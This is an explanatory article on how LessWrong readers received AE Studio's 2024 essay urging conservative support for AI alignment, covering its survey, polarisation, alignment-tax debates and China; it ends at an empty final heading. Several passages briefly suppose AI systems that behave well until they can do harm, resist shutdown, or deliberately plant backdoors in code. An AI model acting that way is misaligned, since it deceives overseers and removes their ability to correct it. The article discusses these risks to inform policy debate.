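# How LessWrong received AE Studio's "Making a conservative case for alignment"

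## What the post argued and where it appeared

Philip Gubbins and colleagues at AE Studio, a software consultancy with an AI research arm, published the essay *Making a conservative case for alignment* on the discussion site LessWrong on 15 November 2024. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election ten days earlier, and his Republican party was about to control both houses of Congress. The essay is about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act reliably as intended. Gubbins and his colleagues had spent some months pitching alignment to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won, and they wanted to show others in the field how they did it.

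LessWrong opened in 2009 as a site for essays on how to reason well, and much of the early argument about the dangers of advanced AI took place there. Its readership overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Many people in both groups worry about existential risk (x-risk), which here means the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Readers vote on posts, and "Making a conservative case for alignment" reached 208 points, a high score for the site.

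AE Studio says it was founded in 2016 under its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, and has about 120 programmers, designers and data scientists. From 2021 it worked on brain-computer interfaces, partly hoping they would enhance human intelligence in time to help with alignment. When OpenAI's GPT models began to improve quickly, the company decided this route was too slow and turned to alignment directly, funding the research from its consulting profits. It calls its method "neglected approaches", meaning unconventional lines of research that few others pursue. The company reasons that any one of them will probably fail, but that trying enough of them makes a success more likely. Gubbins notes on his EA Forum profile that the chief executive is an effective altruist, so the post was written from within the community it addressed, about politicians who were mostly outside it.

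### The argument

Reduced to its steps, the case runs as follows.

1. Republicans will govern during a critical period for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The authors thought this almost certain.
2. Hardly anyone who works on alignment is a conservative. Over 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in AE Studio's own survey identified as something else, so the authors treated the conservative case as one more neglected direction.
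3. Keeping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in a basic sense. Conservatives want to preserve what a civilisation has built, and an AI that escapes human control puts all of it at stake. The authors' model here is Herman Kahn, the RAND Corporation strategist who made "thinking the unthinkable" about nuclear war a respectable activity in the 1950s.
4. Alignment need not slow progress, nor does it require opposition to open-source AI. If alignment research makes systems more useful, then money spent on it also buys American technological leadership. The authors wanted light regulation and a great deal of research.
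5. America has to lead China on both capability and safety. An AGI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, so arriving first with an unreliable system wins nothing lasting.
6. The federal government should therefore fund a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with neglected approaches among the work it pays for.

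The post's argument depends mostly on the claim that alignment need not slow progress. The authors expected the incoming government to refuse any safety measure that made AI much less capable or competitive. They also conceded that many of their ideas look more plausible if researchers discover alignment techniques that improve performance, which AE Studio calls a negative alignment tax. The appeal to conservative instinct matters less to the argument than the title suggests. The authors themselves wrote that Kahn's outlook is intuitive to liberals too, and few people of any party favour human extinction.

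They gave some reasons to think this government might listen. Trump had described "super duper AI" as plausible and frightening. His daughter Ivanka had endorsed *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast AGI within a few years, and Elon Musk, who has long warned about AI, looked likely to have influence. They also adopted the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that Republicans are less prone than the left to attach unrelated social goals to technical policy. These reasons rest on a few public remarks and a judgement of temperament, about people the post called "extremely high-variance characters", and they support little more than trying to talk to them.

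The authors discussed China more carefully than the slogan of winning a race would imply. They reported that Xi Jinping had said AI would determine the fate of mankind and must stay controllable, and that some observers describe him as a "doomer". In a footnote, they advised taking such statements from the Chinese Communist Party with a few grains of salt, but added that several China specialists they had consulted believed Xi's concern was real. They concluded that America should project strength, on the theory that authoritarian leaders respond better to it than to accommodation.

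In the comments, one reader found "almost certainly" too confident for the claim about a critical period. The reply was that the authors were not predicting AGI during Trump's presidency, only that developments in those years would prove critical to it. This claim is much weaker and safer, since almost any four years of fast progress would satisfy it. It is still enough for the post's argument, because what Congress funds in 2025 could matter a good deal even if AGI arrives in 2035.

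The other exchange was about the title. A reader had expected a case for alignment from minimal assumptions, because in technical writing a "conservative" estimate is one that assumes as little as possible. The comments include proposals to write "politically conservative" or to capitalise the C, but the title stayed as it was.

### The survey behind the 98% figure

The figure comes from two questionnaires that AE Studio ran in early 2024, one for alignment researchers and one for effective altruists outside technical alignment. The company recruited nearly all respondents by posting a Google Form on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In its call for participants, *Survey for alignment researchers*, AE Studio promised anonymity and said the form would take 10 to 20 minutes. The company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Researchers living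 on grants were eligible, as were effective altruists who put more than five hours a week into a specific cause.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservatives, or 1.6% of the roughly 375 respondents, which is the basis for the post's claim that "over 98%" were not conservative. Among alignment researchers alone, the share of conservatives was about 3%. Not all the non-conservatives were on the left. Around 80% of the effective altruists identified as progressive to some extent, but only about 55% of the alignment researchers did. The other researchers held a wide range of views, and many wrote in their own labels, which the company grouped as "other".

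When the results came out, readers reasonably questioned how far to trust a sample of volunteers. One had quit the survey partway through, finding it long and the questions uninteresting, and suspected that established researchers would ignore a survey from a little-known company, leaving junior people to answer it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of its alignment respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year, and it pointed to a list of employers that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the EA Forum comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic with data from much larger surveys of the movement disputed the company's finding that effective altruists rated AI risk below global health and animal welfare. In the critic's data, the most engaged members favoured AI risk.

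The second dispute is a reason for caution about the survey's finer results, but it barely changes the political figure. If conservatives had been only half as likely as everyone else to fill in the form, their true share would still be about 3%. The distortion could be larger, because both recruiting forums draw on the same circles, and a conservative engineer who works on AI reliability but reads neither forum would never have seen the invitation. Still, among the survey's intended population, the shortage of conservatives is too large for ordinary sampling error to explain.

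The same survey partly conflicts with the post's claim that alignment does not require slowing down AI development. Over 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing it. The researchers also tended to reject the idea that alignment and capability research exclude each other, which supports the post's case, but a lawmaker who heard only that alignment does not require a slowdown would have had a poor idea of what most of them wanted.

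### The meetings with lawmakers

The authors described several months of conversations with representatives on the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks. They began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI model, and scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. They wrote that these explanations consistently produced moments of "oh shit, this seems like a big deal", and that examples of weak security at the leading AI laboratories and worries about Chinese theft of intellectual property added urgency.

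They turned to policy only after that. In the authors' experience, people needed time to take in what AGI would mean, and then began to suggest measures of their own, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute and preparation for AGI at the Pentagon. Lawmakers were also receptive to the Manhattan Project idea. When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, the authors' clearest answer was to fund neglected approaches.

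This is encouraging but weak evidence. The authors didn't say how many meetings they had, name any of the officials, or point to any bill or budget line that followed. People who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to it than their colleagues, and congressional staff are practised at leaving visitors with a good impression. The authors themselves claimed only "hints of progress" and said they were fairly new to policy.

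One commenter asked how many ordinary conservatives the authors had spoken to, noting that the post never mentions Christianity and suggesting that this might reflect a poor understanding of how the median conservative sees the world. The authors replied that they were trying to reach policymakers in Washington, who are not median conservatives. The post's method is therefore meant for a small professional audience, and the authors did not try to answer whether the same arguments would persuade Republican voters.

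The AE Studio writers advised others to build relationships around shared values before asking for policy commitments, and not to feign allegiance. They wanted more "genuine conservatives" explaining the technology to lawmakers, rather than people who were "kinda pretending". They credited their own reception partly to their standing as "conservative-leaning voices", without saying which of them were conservatives. The survey found only six conservatives in a sample of 375, so few people in the field can follow this advice honestly. Most LessWrong readers could at best help by finding and briefing someone else.

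*Making a conservative case for alignment* says in a footnote that its authors were at first reluctant to promote neglected approaches in Washington because AE Studio did this work itself. Others urged them to be more direct, and they were glad they listened, since conservatives received the idea well. The disclosure is to their credit, but a lawmaker asking what would solve alignment still heard the answer from a firm whose own research would qualify for the funding. By November 2026 AE Studio was advertising itself as ready for government contracts, and three federal procurement marketplaces for defence and intelligence work had assessed its research as eligible for awards. None of this shows that the advice was wrong, but it is a reason to want a second opinion on that recommendation.

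### "Politics is the mind-killer"

Near the top, "Making a conservative case for alignment" reminds readers that "politics is the mind-killer". The phrase is a common saying on LessWrong and comes from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay that the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, first published in February 2007. Yudkowsky argues that being on the losing side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed, so people still treat political arguments as soldiers, backing every argument on their own side and attacking every argument on the other, whatever its merits. Someone who weighs evidence fairly at work may stop doing so as soon as a question becomes partisan.

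Yudkowsky's practical advice was narrower than the slogan. He advised writers making a point about science or reasoning to avoid examples from current politics, and to use something like Louis XVI if they needed a political example. His example of bad practice came from artificial intelligence, where a standard exercise asked students whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist, given that he was a Quaker and a Republican, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Yudkowsky wondered whether the point was to make Republicans feel unwelcome on AI courses. But he said he was not telling people to be apolitical, and that when a topic really is political they should discuss it and leave out the gratuitous digs.

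On that reading, the AE Studio post breaks no rule by mentioning Republicans, since nobody can discuss how to approach a Republican government without doing so. Some of its phrasing is harder to defend. The authors contrasted Trump's remarks with what they called Kamala Harris's "DEI-flavored" comments on AI risk (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion), and they dismissed some rival efforts as attempts to "make AI woke". These are the kind of digs Yudkowsky had in mind, and the argument did not need them.

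### The shape of the discussion

Several commenters welcomed the outreach, some because they feared that AI safety would otherwise become a Democratic cause. One objected that any reference to party or ideology, even a well-meant one, would help bring that about. The most detailed critical reply supported talking to Republicans but argued that the authors were telling them something false about what alignment requires. A self-described centrist who votes for conservatives and doubts the more alarming forecasts judged, section by section, which parts of the pitch would be persuasive.

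About half of the comment text concerns pronouns and community norms rather than lawmakers. One reader attributed the 98% figure partly to the community's expectations about preferred pronouns, and the replies moved on to transgender identity, free speech and who feels welcome at rationalist gatherings.

The post drew less attention on the EA Forum, where a user named Larks shared it on 17 November 2024. Larks quoted the opening paragraphs without the sentence that contained "almost certainly". The link received 44 points, and a mirror of the forum shows no comments on it.

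## Whether appealing to conservatives prevents or causes polarisation

The post's warmest supporter in the comments thought it "might be the most important alignment idea in a while". The supporter added the danger of polarisation to the post's reasons for talking to Republicans. When an issue is polarised, people judge it by which party holds which view. The supporter thought this had "completely derailed" the discussion of climate change and could do the same to alignment, which is also new and based on science.

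The argument is that Democrats will probably take up AI safety, as people were guessing in late 2024, and Republicans will then oppose it because it belongs to the other party. After that, evidence won't change many people's minds on either side. But if conservatives take up existential risk early, Republicans won't have that reason to oppose it. The supporter suggested putting existential risk, at least, "on the conservative side" for the next four years, and for longer if this kept polarisation down.

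Appealing to conservatives could give Democrats a reason to oppose alignment. One supporter of this approach hoped to avoid that because liberals already had their own worries about AI, such as harm to artists and bias in AI systems. Conservatives would worry that human extinction or obsolescence would end their values and way of life. Each party would then have its own reasons to want AI under control, and neither would gain much by opposing the whole idea.

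*Making a conservative case for alignment* gives some evidence that the first step was already under way. Five Democrats and no Republicans had recently signed a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, and the authors suspected that members of both parties would have signed such a letter six to eight months earlier. One letter is weak evidence, since members of Congress often sign letters with colleagues they already work with. The Republican platform of July 2024 is better evidence. In it, the party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which the party claimed held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

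Climate politics gives less support to the last step, because some prominent Republicans took up the issue early. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and John McCain, the party's nominee in 2008, had sponsored a bill to cap emissions, but the parties still divided over climate. A defender of the argument could say that these were individuals and the party as a whole never made the issue its own, but AE Studio was also trying to win over individuals.

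The self-described centrist who went through the post section by section explained differently why people reject warnings. People who are sure that the only solution on offer is wrong will reject the argument that leads to it, and the centrist considered this good logic. The centrist advised persuading people of the facts and letting them come up with their own solutions, which is roughly what AE Studio said had happened in its meetings. On this account, early conservative support would last only as long as conservatives could accept the remedies. Republican support for climate policy faded as that policy came to mean taxes and rules on fossil fuels, and conservative support for AI policy could fade in the same way however early the outreach began.

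The centrist also gave a reason to keep the climate comparison out of the pitch, though it may be a good reason for AI safety researchers to talk to Republicans. Conservatives have heard people on the left claim that global warming will kill everyone, the centrist wrote, and they find it easy to tune out the next prediction of upheaval.

### The glue trap

The main objection came from a commenter who thought "Making a conservative case for alignment" mentioned "politics is the mind-killer" but missed its lesson. The commenter argued that people who want to speed AI up, people who want a pause and everyone in between lose once the subject becomes partisan, because movement in any direction gets harder.

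The critic argued that the political framing was either harmful or unnecessary. If an argument works on conservatives because of something that makes them conservative, it will almost unavoidably put off people who aren't, either directly or because the careful version gets lost in public. If the argument doesn't depend on anything specifically conservative, the post could have made it without mentioning conservatives. From this the critic drew a strict rule that "any mention, literally at all, of ideology or party" courts disaster, and counted the word "conservative" in the post's title as a breach. The critic had no objection to sending arguments to whoever held power, as long as the arguments stayed apolitical.

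The critic compared the situation to an insect in a glue trap, which gets another limb stuck each time it tries to push itself free. Saying that AI safety isn't a left-wing cause links it with the left again, and anyone who corrects the speaker will probably mention the parties too. The critic considered the damage basically irreversible, at least in the few years remaining before advanced AI.

The critic's examples were Covid masks and the arguments then going on about Elon Musk. Masks do show how quickly Americans can make a practical question partisan, but they are weaker evidence for the critic's remedy of apolitical argument. American health agencies argued for masks in medical terms, without appealing to party, and politicians and broadcasters made the subject partisan anyway. This suggests that apolitical argument is not enough to prevent polarisation.

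The authors replied that they would agree if AI safety had not already started to become partisan, but "the fly is already a bit stuck". For almost a year, they wrote, the left had been attaching its own causes to AI safety, and the right was coming to see it as something like "woke BS stifling rapid innovation". They agreed with the critic that avoiding a catastrophe is not a partisan goal, but said that in their experience people in Washington were losing sight of that, and hardly anyone had explained why the risk should matter to someone on the right.

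The first part of this reply doesn't meet the objection. The critic's insect is also already stuck, and struggling makes things worse for it. AE Studio needed to show that a conservative case would reduce polarisation. Its remark about the missing conservative case comes closer. If Republicans hear about AI risk only from Democrats, they will associate the argument with that party, and will keep doing so if nobody else makes it. This is plausible, but AE Studio's evidence for it came from private meetings, while the critic was worried about what happens in public. An organisation could hold the meetings without publishing its methods, but it would then lose the main benefit of publishing, since AE Studio wanted many other organisations to take up the work.

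Another supporter defended discussing politics. The commenter read the post as proposing to spread true information by finding common ideological ground, not to form an alliance with conservative politicians. They thought people worried about existential risk were already heavily partisan, which would make it hard to communicate with the incoming government and help turn the subject into a partisan issue. They argued that avoiding the "mere mention of politics" would make it harder to think clearly about these problems.

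That seems right for people making plans. A group that cannot discuss which party controls Congress, or how few of its members know any Republicans, will plan badly. But the critic had pointed out that the post was public, and so is any frank planning discussion on LessWrong. Anyone can read it, including people looking for proof that AI safety is a political project.

### Where the dilemma holds

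The dilemma depends on the claim that an argument suited to conservative values will offend people with other values, but often those people just care less about the value in question. A liberal who puts little weight on preserving old institutions has no reason to resent being told that an uncontrolled AI could destroy those institutions.

Americans sometimes reach the same political conclusion from different values. In 2018, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted for the First Step Act, which shortened some federal prison sentences. Some conservatives wanted to save money or believed in giving offenders a second chance. Their arguments did not drive away liberals, many of whom were concerned about racial disparities in sentencing.

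The critic could answer that such arguments belong on the harmless side of the dilemma, so they don't need the political framing. But a speaker with half an hour has to choose which consequences of losing control of AI to talk about, and it is sensible to choose the ones the listener already cares about. The choice of speaker also matters, and the dilemma doesn't address it because it is only about the content of arguments. The centrist thought conservatives would be better at convincing other conservatives, because people expect a political opponent's argument to have a hidden purpose.

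The post's appeal to preserving what a civilisation has built doesn't depend on treating liberals as the opponent, but its remarks about "woke" AI do.

China is a harder case. One early commenter, who was excited about AE Studio's outreach, complained that some proposals for international AI agreements have a "kum ba yah" tone, which strikes people in Washington as more naive than Democratic. The commenter recommended arguing from American interests, which dominate foreign policy under both parties, and noted that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. Republicans can accept that argument for restraint, and Democrats have little reason to object to it.

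"Making a conservative case for alignment" puts more emphasis on beating China, and talk of a race did put off some readers in the same thread. One wrote a satirical dialogue about two drivers playing Chicken, the game in which the first to swerve loses, and later commented that the Chinese had shown no interest in racing. Another argued that Republicans are the more hawkish party on China and so would be less willing to end an AI arms race. This reader also thought Reagan was a poor precedent, because the superpower he dealt with was liberalising and close to collapse. So the critic was right about some of the post's arguments, but the rule against ever mentioning ideology goes too far.

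Avoiding polarisation also requires people with different values to end up wanting the same policy. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should not kill them. But a conservative may conclude that America should spend heavily on research and regulate lightly, while a liberal concludes that the government should license AI companies. They may still fight along party lines over legislation even if they agree about the danger.

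The critic's best remaining point is that each audience can hear what the other is told. A speaker who gives conservatives one reason and liberals another may look two-faced when recordings of both speeches circulate. The damage should be small if both reasons are true and the speaker would happily give either one to either audience. AE Studio in effect tried this when it published its pitch to Republicans on a site with very few conservative readers, and the post's high score suggests that most readers were not offended. But LessWrong readers are used to examining arguments, and an ordinary Democratic voter might have reacted differently.

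### Lawmakers and ordinary conservatives

The critic found the framing too conservative, but the reader who noticed that the post never mentions Christianity suspected that it was not conservative enough. AE Studio replied that it was addressing policymakers in Washington, not conservative laypeople.

This is a fair answer for AE Studio's immediate purpose. Voters don't follow most technical subjects closely, so lawmakers have some freedom to act on private advice about them. It is a weaker answer about polarisation, because lawmakers also have to win primaries. A Republican who privately accepts the case for alignment may still vote against it if Republican voters have come to see it as a Democratic cause, and meetings in Washington do little to prevent voters from seeing it that way. Another reader did suggest reaching a mass conservative audience by having Yudkowsky appear on the conservative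 broadcaster Glenn Beck's show.

A Christian case for alignment would also severely test the dilemma. An argument that AI threatens beings made in the image of God rests on a belief that many LessWrong readers reject. Those readers could still welcome the argument if it led churches to ask for something the readers already wanted. They would have more reason to object if the speaker also blamed unbelievers for the danger.

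### The record in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the psychology professor geoffreymiller published *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He had told the conference that superintelligent AI would ruin work, marriage and religion, among other things. In the comments he said that he might stress inequality instead when talking to liberals. This supports the outreach side, because both arguments lead to the same demand. But he also described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists", which is the kind of remark the critic feared.

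Polls give little support to either side's fear of polarisation. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported something closer to what the supporter feared. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and compared it to climate warnings.

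In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Many signers were pastors, according to Gizmodo. The letter supports the outreach side. Its organiser, Humans First, began as a nonpartisan project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with effective altruist funding. Opponents attacked the group as a front for effective altruists, which its chair, Amy Kremer, denied. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported that the group's conservative rebrand in April, if anything, inflamed these attacks, which supports the critic of outreach. But the attacks had apparently helped prompt the rebrand, so they began while Humans First was still nonpartisan.

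## Whether the pitch misstated what alignment requires

In the longest critical comment in the thread, a critic left party politics mostly aside and asked whether AE Studio was telling lawmakers the truth. They thought outreach to Republicans was important, and they liked the search for neglected approaches because little else in technical alignment looked promising. They also agreed that Trump's unpredictability might help, since an adequate response to AI would have to be unusual. But they thought several of the pitch's assumptions were probably false, and that the conservative-friendly case "doesn't stand up at all".

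The dispute is mainly about the claim in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that a conservative approach to alignment "doesn't require slowing progress". The post bases this claim on the condition that alignment research makes systems more useful. The critic argued that even if it does, the approach could still require slowing progress.

### Several meanings of "alignment"

"Aligned" can mean that an AI system appears to behave acceptably for now. It can also refer to what the critic called "notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking word for making sure that AI doesn't kill everybody. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb meets the first, lower standard, but its refusal is weak evidence of whether a far more capable successor, working unsupervised, would let people shut it down.

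Researchers inside the AI companies make the same distinction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) called most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Other commenters used "alignment" to refer to whom an AI obeys. The self-described centrist wrote that alignment with the user is an important capability, because a tool that does what its user wants is a better tool. AE Studio agreed. The supporter who worried about polarisation thought it would be easier to build an AGI that follows instructions from about five authorised people than one that pursues the good of all humanity. The supporter argued that people could still correct such a system, and that those in charge, if they had any compassion, could later use it to build something with better values. Another reader doubted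 that aligning an AI to one group's values is easier, since groups rarely have a clearly stated ideology. The supporter accepted this, and said the advantage comes from following instructions without having to infer anyone's values.

Alignment in the centrist's sense requires no sacrifice, almost by definition. A lawmaker who hears "alignment makes AI better" will probably think of that sense and agree. This becomes a problem if the lawmaker then concludes that preventing extinction also requires no sacrifice.

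### From some research to enough research

The critic saw a similar slide in what the authors wrote about alignment research. The statement "alignment research makes AI more capable" has at least four readings:

1. Some alignment research makes AI more capable.
2. All alignment research does.
3. Some body of research that would be enough to align much more powerful systems does.
4. Some body of research that would be enough, and that researchers are likely to complete, does.

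AE Studio's evidence supports the weakest reading, that some research has this effect. But telling Congress that nobody needs to slow down requires evidence for the last reading.

Suppose making advanced AI safe takes five separate discoveries, and only two of them also improve products. Companies will pay for those two, but the other three may come too late, however profitable the first two were. The critic therefore added the condition that research driven by innovation must, with high probability, produce enough safety before an unrecoverable catastrophe. The critic thought this almost certainly false and asked the authors for any version of the claim that they thought had even a 5% chance of being true.

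The comment gives little argument for "almost certainly". But AE Studio was advising lawmakers, so it had to supply the evidence. Its evidence included its own survey, in which about 65% of alignment researchers denied that the two kinds of work are "mutually exclusive". A reader had pointed out that the phrase means no overlap at all, so people can reject the statement while believing the two goals conflict most of the time.

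### Ability and tendency

The critic's most important distinction is between being able to behave well and tending to do so. AE Studio had quoted a 2022 Anthropic paper on training helpful and harmless assistants, which described behaving in an aligned fashion as "just another capability". The paper reported that safety training made small models less capable in some ways but improved large ones. The critic replied that this capability is the ability to behave well. Nobody sensible doubts that a superintelligent AI would have that ability, the critic argued, and the important question is whether it would use it.

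While AI systems are weak, many of their failures come from inability, such as misunderstanding a request or not knowing that an answer is dangerous. Training that fixes these failures makes a system both safer and more useful. A system capable of causing a catastrophe on its own will already understand what people want. The remaining problem will be making it reliably act on that understanding, and the critic saw no reason to expect that solving this would add any capability.

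"No reason" is a slight overstatement. Customers will still prefer AI agents that don't lie to them or delete their files, so companies will have a commercial motive to train good tendencies as well as abilities. But that motive only applies to failures that customers notice, and a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something terrible won't lose any sales before then.

The critic applied the same test to AE Studio's favourite research direction, which the company hoped would produce "prosocial" systems that consider others' interests when making decisions. AE Studio wrote that this could work if researchers implemented it "in the right ways". The critic was happy for people to try, but thought that working out the right ways was almost all of the problem.

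### Why the alignment tax can't fall below zero

An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned system. The critic defined it, for a fixed level of capability, as the cost of the cheapest aligned system minus the cost of the cheapest system of any kind. The tax can't be negative, because an aligned system is also a system, so the cheapest system of any kind can't cost more than the cheapest aligned one.

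Some invented costs, in millions of dollars, show how this works:

| Situation | Cheapest unaligned system | Cheapest aligned system | Cheapest of any kind | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| A new alignment technique cuts costs | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Someone copies the technique without its safety part | 70 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Nobody knows how to build an aligned system | 100 | none | 100 | infinite |

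In the second situation, the tax is zero on the critic's definition, because the aligned system has become the cheapest one available. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* could be read as giving a tax of minus 20 (80 minus 100), because it compares the aligned system with "an unaligned alternative", although it also describes the best case as no tax.

The disagreement so far is about wording, since AE Studio would welcome the second situation whatever it was called. The third situation is the real difficulty, because if developers can keep the part of a technique that improves performance and drop the part that makes it safe, the tax comes back. The critic also disliked the word "tax" because it can suggest to newcomers that people already know how to align very powerful systems. The critic thought the fourth situation might describe the present for those systems, and found it odd to talk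 of lowering an infinite tax.

### What AE Studio meant by a negative tax

AE Studio had set out its looser sense in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published on LessWrong about two months before the conservative pitch. In this sense, a tax is negative when a system's alignment properties make it more capable. The best case AE Studio could imagine was a technique guaranteed to eliminate existential risk that improved performance so much that anyone trying to build AGI would have to use it. Competition would then push companies towards safety even if they didn't care about it.

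Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. RLHF makes models less toxic, and every leading laboratory adopted it because it also makes them much better at following requests. The authors noted that GPT-4 was far more useful after this training than before it.

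Commenters on that post disputed the example. One argued that teaching a model to answer questions makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while teaching it to refuse dangerous questions makes it safer and slightly less useful. The large gain in usefulness from the first can hide the small loss from the second. Another commenter suspected that the model would become even more capable if human raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, which is the case in the third row of the table. AE Studio answered that RLHF changes much more than whether a model refuses, and that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability. This is true of RLHF as companies used it in 2024, but raters can change what they reward, so RLHF is a poor example of a technique whose safety and capability benefits are inseparable.

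A third commenter described what a positive alignment tax might look like. The untrained model would occasionally write professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, and the trained model would reliably write beginner's code without one. GPT-4 was nothing like this, because its untrained version was mostly bad at doing what people asked.

In these exchanges, the authors conceded that alignment research can improve AI on average without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. They had also written in the post that it would be unwise to "plow ahead" with capabilities while no robust technique of this kind existed. That warning is the best evidence that the conservative pitch misstated the position. By AE Studio's own account, avoiding a slowdown depended on a discovery nobody had made, and a lawmaker deserved to hear that. The authors came close to admitting this near the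 end of the pitch, but they had already made the claim about slowing down without that condition.

### Hard truths and a ten-to-one bet

The critic's policy conclusion was the opposite of AE Studio's. The critic argued that AI development very probably needs to slow down and that the most advanced systems will need serious regulation. Because people understand the risks so poorly, the critic expected that governments will probably have to choose between rules that are too strict and rules that are dangerously lax. The critic agreed that light regulation is best for less advanced systems. The critic also wanted any strategy for Washington to include telling policymakers hard truths at some point. It didn't impress the critic that conservatives had liked hearing about negative taxes, since most people like being told that something they want is free.

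AE Studio considered it a safe bet that a Republican government would not tolerate a significant alignment tax. The critic thought politicians would tolerate one if they grasped the scale of the danger. They offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would accept a significant tax before research produced a negative one for systems capable of causing an existential catastrophe on their own. "Republicans are more flexible than reality," the critic wrote, while admitting that the bet would be hard to settle.

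AE Studio's own experience supports the critic. The company had reported that lawmakers began to propose measures themselves once they understood the technology, which suggests that there is no fixed limit on the burdens they will accept. The Trump allies who asked in 2026 for government testing before release were also accepting some delay. But testing is a small burden compared with a long slowdown, so their letter doesn't show whether they would accept one.

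Advocates have a practical reason to save the hard points for later, since someone who opens with a demand to halt a profitable industry may not get a second meeting. The critic would allow this delay, having asked only that the truth appear somewhere in the strategy. But that request does rule out opening with a reassurance that the speaker will have to withdraw, because a lawmaker who has repeated it in public will feel misled. AE Studio never replied to this comment in the thread.

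### A Manhattan Project for safety

Another commenter loved the post and considered the work critically important, but worried about the proposed Manhattan Project for AI safety. The commenter asked how anyone would persuade the people in charge to make it advance safety more than capabilities. Governments and companies have often redirected programmes from their original purpose. Members of Congress might sincerely fund a safety project and see it do the reverse because the person appointed to run it was more hawkish than they expected.

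The authors didn't answer this question in the thread either, though it is a good one. The original Manhattan Project is an example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb, and the work continued after it was clear that Germany would not have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason in 1944, but hardly anyone followed him.

The idea of a negative tax makes this harder to prevent. If good alignment research is supposed to make AI more capable, a project that produces more capable AI can always present that as a success. "The case for a negative alignment tax" itself warned about "safetywashing", which means passing off capability gains with no real safety benefit as safety progress. A safety project would need some way to tell real safety progress from safetywashing, such as outside reviewers with the power to stop funding, but the pitch didn't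 propose one.

### Playing Chicken with China

The commenter who wanted advocates to argue from American interests also said that people interested in international AI agreements should study the Cold War, the Iran nuclear deal and the last few decades of relations with China. In the commenter's view, any deal with a rival would have to clearly benefit the United States and include a way to verify that the other side complies.

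The satirical dialogue was a reply to this. Sophistico is about to race his car at Galactico's in a game of Chicken, and Simplicio tells him not to play because both drivers will be worse off. Sophistico finds this naive. He would rather not play, but if he turns first, Galactico will call him a chicken. He says that steering is "simply a matter of engineering" and that they have never crashed before. Simplicio points out that he has doubled the horsepower and tied a rock to the pedal, and that the contest will tempt each driver to turn a little later each time.

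The steering stands for alignment, so the joke challenges the same assumption as the long critique, that there is time to solve alignment at racing speed. AE Studio's plan to lead on both capability and safety depends on that assumption. The comparison with Chicken may even understate the danger of racing. In Chicken, a driver who keeps going wins if the other swerves. But AE Studio accepted that an uncontrolled AGI would endanger its makers too, so racing could end in disaster for America even if no other country took part.

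The dialogue's author, who thought China wasn't racing, later said the dialogue would end with Galactico asking "race? What race?" *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, gives this view some support. It quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI picked these statements to show a willingness to cooperate, and China gave up little by making them. The memo traces that willingness to a Chinese government plan from 2017. The same plan set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so China may well want an agreement, but it is also competing.

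The reader who considered Republicans the more hawkish party on China reasoned that each party is less willing to end an arms race with the country it regards as the greater threat. Democrats would therefore be worse on nuclear risk, because they were more hawkish on Russia, a mainly military rival, and Republicans would be worse on AI, because they were more hawkish on China, a mainly economic one. The earlier commenter had cited the first Trump administration's Abraham Accords as a Republican diplomatic success, but on this view they prove nothing, because they brought American partners together against a shared enemy.

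Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, had a different experience in Washington. He wrote in a comment before the 2024 election that Republican members of Congress and staff were far more willing than many effective altruists in Washington to consider that Xi was probably worried about AI doom, and to ask how America could best use this. This is only one visitor's impression from a single week. Using a rival's fear also differs from making a deal with him, although a government that takes the fear seriously has at least one reason to try for a deal.

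### Models that can behave well and don't

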